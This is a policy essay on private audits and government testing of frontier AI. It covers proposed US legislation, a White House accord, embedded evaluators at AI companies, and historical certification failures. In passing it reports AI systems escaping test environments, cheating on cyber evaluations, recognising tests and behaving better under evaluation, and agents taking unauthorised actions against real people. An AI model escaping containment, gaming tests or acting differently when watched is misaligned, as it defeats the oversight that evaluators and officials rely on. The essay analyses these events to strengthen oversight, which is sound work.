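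Representative Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week and argued that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The bill would require the developer to report such an escape to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. But the report would be confidential, and even Congress would receive only anonymised, combined information about incidents once a year. The bill would inform officials much faster, but it would not guarantee that the public heard about a similar escape.

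The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, objects to the pre-emption and says that whistleblowers would have no avenue for reporting violations. That is slightly too strong, because the confidential channel for safety incidents accepts reports from any member of the public, presumably including employees. But the channel is not designed for other violations, such as misleading an IVO. The June draft would have given whistleblowers across the industry rights that they could not sign away, but the July bill dropped them. This is a serious omission in a system that relies on private checks, because an employee may be the only person who knows that the company has hidden something from its verifier.

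Other groups were more positive. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, had concerns about the June draft but praised the new bill's narrower pre-emption and "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, endorsed the bill in August after the sponsors responded to its criticisms, according to Capitol Releases.

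### Where the bill stands

The House referred the July bill, H.R. 9925, to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had wanted a committee to take up the bill that month and to add rules on containing models, following the Hugging Face incident.

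Trahan has since rewritten the bill. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version still relies on IVOs and sets no binding federal safety standards, but no longer overrides stronger state laws. That change would remove one of the main objections to the July bill and could let the Illinois audits go ahead. It may also have lost the bill some support. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

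Two rival bills appeared at the start of December. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would also use IVOs but would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. If officials based their approval mainly on an IVO's report, the IVO's findings would in effect determine whether the model could be released. Neither version of the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO's findings that much legal weight.

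The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. The government would also have to compete with the developers it oversees to hire people who can test frontier models.

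## The White House accord and the auditors AI companies hire

None of these bills has passed, but six companies have promised President Trump to hire outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns the AI developer xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

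### What the companies promised

Under the accord, companies that train and release frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether someone fixes the problems;
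- an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from all of them.

The accord set no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines.

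| Step for each company | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

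The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. The standards are also "internal", so six companies could end up with six different sets. The auditor's task is unclear too. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes it as "to monitor model safety", which is much broader than checking whether a company's controls work.

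The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out. They also don't define independence, for example by barring an auditor from owning shares in the company or selling it other services, and they don't require anyone to publish a report. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), there is no penalty for missing a date. A company could hire a firm on 30 December, give it a narrow task, show the result only to its board, and still meet the auditor deadline.

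The administration expects other laws to supply some of the missing pressure. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the task force, and other officials think outside audits and reports to boards have severe consequences under securities law, comparable to traditional government oversight. They have a point, since directors who have read an auditor's warning risk liability if they let the company tell investors that all is well. But securities law mainly protects investors against misleading statements. If a company says little about safety, investors have little to sue over, and people harmed by a model who own no shares would have to rely on another law.

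### Who the auditors are so far

Two of the companies had outside evaluators before the December meeting. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the accord and announces access for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's models breached in July. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, announcing agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord.

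Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not seem to have named an auditor yet.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic now gives six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to its internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

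METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses significant free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. METR therefore has less reason to please Anthropic than a Gujarat auditor had to please a factory. It still has access to lose, because no law requires Anthropic to let it back in.

The first results of this access came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities sooner than its safety plans allow for. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to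 remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

METR had secured the right to say that Anthropic had used its redaction powers, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations.

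Even so, the public learned that Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up from AI was less definite than its public one. The public report in August put the speed-up at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was going 1.97 times as fast.

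METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have reached that conclusion from the public report alone.

METR had criticised the company before getting this level of access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly chosen questions. Redactions also seem to have mattered less then. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.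 The comparison is rough because the subjects were different, but evaluators with deeper access may be able to publish a smaller share of their evidence because they see more secrets.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the terms fall well short of this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes "scoped rules of access".

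| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risk assessments, such as how fast AI is speeding up research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
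| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions, but has no veto | Can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; bars results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | That the company made redactions, and whether they mattered | How redactions and unconfirmed statements weaken its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

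The rules on Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are unusually strict. Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, such as from system logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report that it declined. Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on a pre-approved list.

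Some control over what employees tell assessors is reasonable, because an engineer can be wrong. But an employee with something serious to reveal would often have to reveal it with the employer's knowledge, and many will prefer to say nothing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

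The limit on publishing results about internal models may matter more. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only on released models. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found that the internal model was deceptive, it could tell the committee but not the public. INPO's reviews of nuclear plants were also kept from the public, though government inspectors could at least read them.

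The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help debug and monitor training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work could be very useful for safety, but its role seems closer to a supplier's than an auditor's.

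Payment is less of a problem at Transluce, which accepts none for the pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and has to approve the individual staff members. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the results. That last condition removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable assessment, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

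OpenAI's terms on publication have improved. The contracts it described in 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated all results from unreleased models as confidential. Apollo and Transluce can now control their own conclusions and disclose how OpenAI's restrictions affected them. The AI companies seem to have been reluctant to give up control over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

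### What an audit could establish

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage of AVERI, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Transluce's six-week pilot with selected documents is evidently nearer the bottom.

The levels describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves, not what the conclusion is about. An extremely thorough audit could still answer only an easy question. Suppose a company commits in its safety framework to stop using a model internally if the model tries to disable its monitoring in more than one of every 10,000 tasks. An auditor could ask whether the company follows this rule, as the FRONTIER Act's compliance auditors would; whether the rule is good enough, as an IVO would; or whether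 the model is safe.

An auditor can check whether the company follows the rule mostly from records, so even an audit at a low level can be informative, as long as the auditor sees the original logs and not just a summary. The check can still be difficult if the threshold depends on an uncertain estimate, as METR found with Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under the accord's third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, which is close to checking whether the company follows its rule.

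Judging whether the rule is good enough takes much more expertise. The auditor has to decide whether the limit should be one in 10,000 or one in a million, and whether the framework has missed some other danger. This is why Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying". Companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view.

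METR's May review suggests that evaluators can still do useful work by examining a company's reasoning and publishing their objections. But the result is an expert argument that other experts can dispute, and an official who wants a pass or fail will find it hard to use. It is also much less valuable if the evidence is secret, because nobody else can check the argument.

### Why nobody can certify that a model is safe

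Whether the model is safe is the hardest of the three questions, partly because nobody has agreed on how much risk is acceptable. Even if an auditor managed to show that a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 2%, that would not settle whether the company should release it. The published accounts of the accord mention no limit on risk, and the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks would leave the answer to the assessor's judgement.

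Rare events are another problem. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one of every million tasks, and an auditor tests it on 10,000 tasks. The chance of seeing no disaster in n independent tests, if each has a probability p of producing one, is

P(no disaster) = (1 − p)ⁿ

With these numbers the result is about 99%, so the model would almost certainly pass. If people gave it 100 million tasks a day, it would cause about 100 disasters a day. To have a 95% chance of catching such a model, the auditor would need about 3/p tests, or three million. That may be feasible for short tasks that a computer can grade, but not for long projects that an expert has to read.

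The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which may be false. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and could behave better during an evaluation than afterwards, just as some hospitals seem to take more care while inspectors are present. More tests would not solve this, because three million good results are weak evidence if the model could recognise the tests. Cotra raises a related worry, that training may have taught models only to do well on the tests companies use to check their behaviour.

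Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore work inside the company throughout development. The Hugging Face breach came from a model at a much earlier stage than the finished versions that outsiders usually test. Some of the worst risks also depend on company procedures that testing the model alone would not reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of the model. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator, so it benefits if companies accept the argument, but the argument seems right.

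This kind of access helps with the problem of models recognising tests. Auditors can examine records of a model's ordinary work inside the company, which the model is less likely to mistake for a test. Transluce will also be able to read models' raw written reasoning, which might reveal that a model suspects it is being evaluated. The access helps less with rare events and does not address the missing threshold. An honest auditor could say at most that a thorough search, with stated methods and access, found no sign of certain dangers, which is useful to know but falls far short of certifying that a model is safe.

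### The government's own tests

The US government also tests frontier models. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The order also tells federal agencies to develop benchmarks for models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order explicitly creates no licensing or approval requirement. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, which have already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reports.

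These tests have some advantages over a private audit. Officials do not depend on the developer for future business, and they may know things about hostile governments and criminals that a nonprofit doesn't. But the order is narrower than the accord. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes the policy as focused on cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly. Tests in the last month before release also come too late to catch a model that escapes during development, which is the weakness Apollo describes.

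The administration has not published the framework for these tests, so outsiders cannot know what the government tests for beyond the order's general aims, what counts as a bad result, or how officials respond to one. They would find it hard to tell whether a review was demanding or just a formality.

The private assessments are easier for the public to examine. Anyone can read METR's conclusions about Anthropic and its account of what the company redacted, and Transluce has promised to list the requests that OpenAI refuses. In nuclear power the reverse was true, as much was public about the NRC's mistakes at Davis-Besse and almost nothing about INPO's. However, the openness of the AI assessments depends on contracts that two companies chose to sign and could decline to renew. The accord does not require the other four companies to accept similar terms.

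Secrecy about the government's tests is partly justified. The European Commission can also hide its tests from developers, and details of a test on weapons could help someone build a weapon. But the administration could publish the categories of risk it examines, the thresholds it uses and the steps that follow a bad result without revealing any test questions.

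## What the cases share, and whether reliance would weaken public scrutiny

Outside evaluators have only just started work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so nobody knows yet how much officials will rely on their findings. The older cases are a better guide to what might happen if officials do rely on them.

| Case | Legal effect of the private finding | Who chose and paid the checker | Powers the authority kept | What the public could read | Checker's liability | How failures surfaced |
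|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP implants | Condition for selling in the EU | The manufacturer | Inspect, test, ban | That PIP had a certificate | Liable in France, not in Germany | A surgeon's reports, then a state inspection |
| Safe Harbor and TRUSTe | Presumption of adequate data protection | The company, which could also certify itself | US enforcement; Europeans could rarely stop transfers | Member lists | $200,000 settlement | An FTC case and a researcher's comparison of websites |
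| Credit ratings | Fixed effect on capital requirements | Usually the bond issuer | Little discretion over a rating's effect | Most ratings, but not private ones | Agencies claimed free-speech protection | Mass defaults |
| Wirecard | None fixed; officials assumed the accounts were sound | Wirecard | Investigate, normally after a private panel | The audit opinion, but not EY's doubts | €500,000 fine; lawsuits continue | Journalists, then a second audit firm |
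| Swiss bank audits | None fixed; FINMA uses them to supervise | The bank | Inspect, appoint another auditor | No regulatory audit reports | No known case | Unknown, because the reports are secret |
| DORA and SOC 2 reports | Evidence for the bank, without a presumption | The supplier | Inspect the most critical suppliers | Usually nothing | Auditors are outside DORA for now | A whistleblower, in the unproven Delve case |
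| INPO | Accepted way to comply with the training rule | The industry; a plant could not switch | Inspect, fine, close | The accreditation criteria | No known case | The NRC at Peach Bottom, the owner at Davis-Besse |
| Gujarat factories | Compulsory report that officials mostly skimmed | The factory, until the experiment | Inspect, close | Reports went to the factory and the regulator | Loss of certification | Repeat measurements |

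In most of these cases, someone other than the regular checker exposed the failure. The main exception is EY, which reported Wirecard's false bank confirmations, though only after KPMG's investigation. The pattern partly reflects which cases become famous, since there is no scandal to study when a certifier quietly makes a company fix a problem.

Authorities usually kept their legal powers but were slow to use them. The exceptions are Safe Harbor, which restricted when European authorities could act, and the capital rules, which fixed a rating's effect in advance. A private finding can do harm even when it has no fixed legal effect, as with Wirecard's audited accounts, which BaFin was not obliged to trust.

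The company under examination usually chose and paid its checker, but only the Gujarat experiment shows how much difference this makes. INPO's reviewers had no client who could replace them, but nobody outside the industry can tell whether they noticed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Private ratings complicate the pattern because the insurers who bought the bonds also benefited from lenient grades.

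The table doesn't show whether liability makes checkers more careful, and it gives only limited support for publication as a safeguard. Edelman could test TRUSTe's seal because the member list was public, but most of the AAA ratings on mortgage securities were public too, and investors still bought the securities. In nearly every case, outsiders lacked the evidence behind the checker's conclusion.

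### Would private audits replace inspection?

The NRC is the clearest example of an authority cutting its own inspections because of a private body. It relied on INPO's evaluations when it scaled back its special teams, though it kept its resident inspectors.

The danger that reliance would weaken public scrutiny seems smallest under the EU's AI Act. The Commission can evaluate models itself, and it can still question companies that sign the code of practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the office got its enforcement powers.

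Reliance on private assessments is more likely to weaken public scrutiny under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. That version provides for no routine government inspections, so the private assessment would be the main examination from the start. The White House accord has the same weakness, and it doesn't guarantee that officials see the auditor's report.

A law can also require a government examination but allow a model's release before the examination is finished. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, would evaluate the most capable models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

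The requirement would therefore be weakest when CAISI was busiest. Khan suggests either matching CAISI's funding to its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. Eight days after OpenAI published its proposal, Anthropic published a rival one that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that fail its tests. Delays would hurt developers more under Anthropic's proposal, but it is much better suited to catastrophic risk.

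### Would governments build their own expertise?

Credit ratings are the clearest example of how reliance can leave an authority without an alternative. American insurance regulators still automatically convert agencies' ratings of most bonds into their own, and the regulators' analysts only recently gained a limited power to challenge those ratings. In nuclear power, by contrast, the NRC kept inspectors who could judge a plant for themselves.

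The FRONTIER Act would create an office that licenses private verifiers, which needs some expertise, but it would not oblige that office to examine a single model. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group that criticised the bill, is designed to avoid this problem. It would introduce private verifiers gradually and separately for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks:

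- At first, government examiners do all the work, because there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet.
- Once officials certify that enough competent verifiers exist, the developer also hires one, which examines it alongside the government.
- Later, two private verifiers can do most of the work. The developer chooses one and the government assigns the other.

In every phase, the government would still do some of the examinations itself, so that its staff could repeat a verifier's work and recognise a poor result. A marked difference between two assessments would trigger a review. Developers would pay fees through a fund run by the regulator. Private verifiers could check whether a company follows its safety framework, but only the government could decide whether the framework is good enough.

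This design resembles the reformed audits in Gujarat, although developers would still choose half of the verifiers in the last phase. Its main drawback is that it needs a capable public examiner from the first day. ARI asks for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, which Congress would have to provide.

The accord takes nearly the opposite approach. It sets an end-of-December deadline for private auditors but doesn't promise more public examiners. CAISI was small before the companies promised to hire auditors, so private audits can't be the reason for its size. But Congress might treat those audits as a reason not to expand it, as regulators in other fields have done with inspections.

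### Who would see the findings?

INPO is the obvious example of the danger of secrecy. Its reviews covered catastrophic risk, but outsiders still can't read them, and its private warnings replaced some of the NRC's public ones.

The FRONTIER Act would make much more information public, although an IVO could still withdraw a favourable conclusion without the public finding out. The accord does not require companies to publish anything.

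However, government testing can be just as secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised its testing framework in August without releasing it. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". If so, nobody outside the government can assess the grounds for some of its most important decisions about AI.

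Clear publication rules would therefore help whether an official or a private auditor does the examination. The rules should cover the evidence where possible, not just the conclusions. Readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic got mostly conclusions.

### Would certificates block revealing lawsuits?

None of the certificates in the table fully protected a company from victims' lawsuits, so the evidence on this point is indirect. Wirecard best shows what such protection could hide. Investors had seen only a clean audit opinion, but the insolvency administrator gained access to EY's working papers through a lawsuit. In the PIP lawsuits, judges also had to examine which records TÜV's auditors had checked and what the auditors should have learned from them.

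California's failed SB 813 would have been the most serious obstacle to such cases, because it would have let certified developers end many claims before victims obtained internal documents. Connecticut's law is a smaller obstacle. The FRONTIER Act would leave developers open to lawsuits but make verifiers nearly immune, so a court might learn a good deal about the developer but much less about the verifier. The EU's code of practice does not protect companies from victims' claims.

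ARI proposes a stricter rule, under which no examination result would give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability. Verifiers might get some protection at first, while government staff examine the same risks, but would lose it once the system depended on their work. That seems sensible, because immunity does the most damage when nobody else is checking.

OpenAI's proposal rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that it does not settle whether compliance would be a defence in court or only evidence of reasonable care. That would determine how many cases get far enough that companies have to hand over documents.

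Even without a shield, lawsuits are a slow way to learn about a danger, as the long dispute over EY's files shows.

### Would a narrow measure stand for safety?

TÜV certified PIP's quality system and the design of its implants, but a surgeon could easily have taken the certificate as evidence that the implants contained safe gel. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could be misread in a similar way, since it covers how a company manages AI risks, not what its models can do. The FRONTIER Act's compliance audit and the accord's audits of company controls are also narrow. This criticism applies less to Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires adversarial tests of the model itself.

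Tests of the model can also be too narrow. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that an agent's measured ability changes when evaluators raise the limit on the computing power it may use. For example, a model might fail to break into a network when an evaluator allows $100 of computing per attempt, but succeed when an attacker spends $10,000. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A verifier that competes on price would have a reason to run cheaper, less informative tests.

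AISI also found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its tests of cyber capabilities. A high score may therefore reflect a flaw the model found in the test rather than an ability to carry out the attack, and an official who saw only the score could not tell which.

Some dangers have no agreed test. Khan names loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI proposes that CAISI develop the methods with the companies it measures. Khan objects that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could become "an industry regime" in practice. But companies have much of the necessary expertise, and excluding them would probably make the tests worse. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them, and giving a public body the final say.

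### How much can governments examine now?

These dangers would matter less if governments had strong examiners of their own. Three public bodies do most of the government examination in the UK, the EU and the United States, and their funding and legal powers differ greatly.

The British institute is the best equipped. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and access to leading models before their release, according to AISI. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's researchers found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested, including Claude and Gemini. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

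But AISI is a research organisation, not a regulator. It has described its model security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so the companies could presumably withdraw. Public testers can also cause accidents. During one of AISI's cyber tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this itself and later published an investigation into why the model did it.

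The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers and fewer specialists. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press in July that the office had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for enforcement, subject to the 2027 budget. That would help, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

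CAISI is in the weakest position, although most of the leading developers are American. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. IFP, a think tank, puts it at $15 million and considers that too small. Representative Obernolte has said CAISI probably needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

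CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a June letter asking the White House to allow publication if possible. But the British institute published a joint assessment of the Kimi K3 model with CAISI in July, so the halt may not have covered all work with partners.

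CAISI's independence is uncertain too. ABC News reports that CAISI officials have been asked to answer informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials will move there. Critics fear the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

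### The case for private audits

There are so few public examiners that without a private audit there may be no audit at all. This is the best argument for relying on private firms, and it is especially strong in the United States. Congress has not passed a law giving officials access to the companies, whereas METR gained access to Anthropic by agreement and published what it could of its findings. CAISI could not have done the same during the period when it was not publishing.

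A private evaluator with a contractual right to publish is also harder for a government to silence. That matters if officials are under political pressure to protect the industry or punish a particular company. Several evaluators with different methods may notice more than a single agency would, and the companies can pay for work that legislators refuse to fund.

The historical cases give this argument some support. Gujarat's private auditors became much more accurate once their incentives improved, and both INPO and the Swiss audit firms added to what officials could examine themselves. These private audits produced real evidence, even if the authorities or the public could not always make good use of it.

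The best reply is Khan's point that frontier AI has only about five leading developers. The US government uses private assessors for cloud services because it could not examine them all itself, and that reason is much weaker for five companies. With a budget of $100 million a year, CAISI would have $20 million for each developer, compared with $2 million under its present budget of $10 million.

The number of examinations could still grow quickly, because each developer makes several models, updates them and uses some only internally. ARI expects the government could maintain enough expertise, but probably not enough people to examine everything continuously. Khan also considers a mixed system reasonable. They disagree more about when a government should start to depend on private verifiers than about whether those verifiers can be useful.

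Private audits are therefore most likely to strengthen public scrutiny if officials receive the full findings and have staff who can repeat some of the work. The accord guarantees neither. The FRONTIER Act would provide the assessments but not necessarily the staff, and the EU has the legal powers but a rather small team. In all three places, an audit would still be better than nothing if it led officials to ask further questions, but a busy office might simply accept its conclusions.

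### What is different about catastrophic risk

It is more practical for a government to directly examine a few frontier developers than 20,000 factories. But having so few potential clients makes it harder for private verifiers to stay independent. ARI would cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. Even if a verifier worked for all five developers and they paid equally, each would provide 20% of its income, so losing one would hurt it financially.

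Having so few companies also makes it hard to tell whether certification works. Edelman had thousands of websites to compare and the Gujarat researchers had hundreds of factories, but nobody could run a convincing experiment with five AI developers.

The lack of past catastrophes is a bigger problem. Suppose that verifiers certify 20 models and none causes a catastrophe. If each model has the same chance p of causing one, and the models are independent, the chance of this good record is (1 − p)²⁰. To find the 95% upper bound, set this equal to 5%:

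(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

So 20 successes in a row cannot rule out a risk of almost 14% per model at the usual 95% level. The actual risk may be much lower, but the record is too short to show that. The upper bound falls slowly as the record gets longer.

| Certified models without a catastrophe | 95% upper bound on the risk per model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
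| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The record also does little to distinguish a good certifier from a bad one. If each certified model had a 0.1% risk of causing a catastrophe, 20 models would avoid one 98% of the time. With a 1% risk each, they would still avoid one 82% of the time. A careless certifier could therefore truthfully cite a perfect record for years.

The assumptions make these figures optimistic. Models from the same company share training methods and safeguards, and verifiers may use the same tests on all of them. If 20 models have the same hidden weakness, their record is closer to one observation than to 20. The models are also unlikely to be equally risky, because newer ones are usually more capable, so several safe years with weaker models would be poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

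Near misses can provide some of the missing evidence because they happen more often than accidents. The nuclear industry learned from badly adjusted valves without waiting for another meltdown, and an AI agent's escape from a test can be similarly informative. Prompt incident reporting is therefore more valuable for frontier AI than for toys or bonds. It works only if companies notice incidents and report them honestly, and if someone outside the company can check.

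Catastrophic harm may also be irreversible. Many women could have their PIP implants removed, and courts could award them money. Courts could do little to remedy mass death, and revoking a verifier's licence afterwards would protect people only from later harm. Several of the failures in the table were discovered through injuries, defaults or missing money, which would be far too late for a catastrophe caused by frontier AI. Repeat measurements and whistleblowers' reports can reveal problems before harm occurs, so they deserve more weight in rules for frontier AI than they had in most of the older systems.

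Mitch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about protecting models from theft and misuse. They think strict, government-led regimes may be justified if decision-makers believe frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, while a more moderate view of the risk could justify lighter, industry-led schemes. People who agree about how well auditors work may therefore still disagree about private certification, mainly because they differ on how bad the worst outcome could be.
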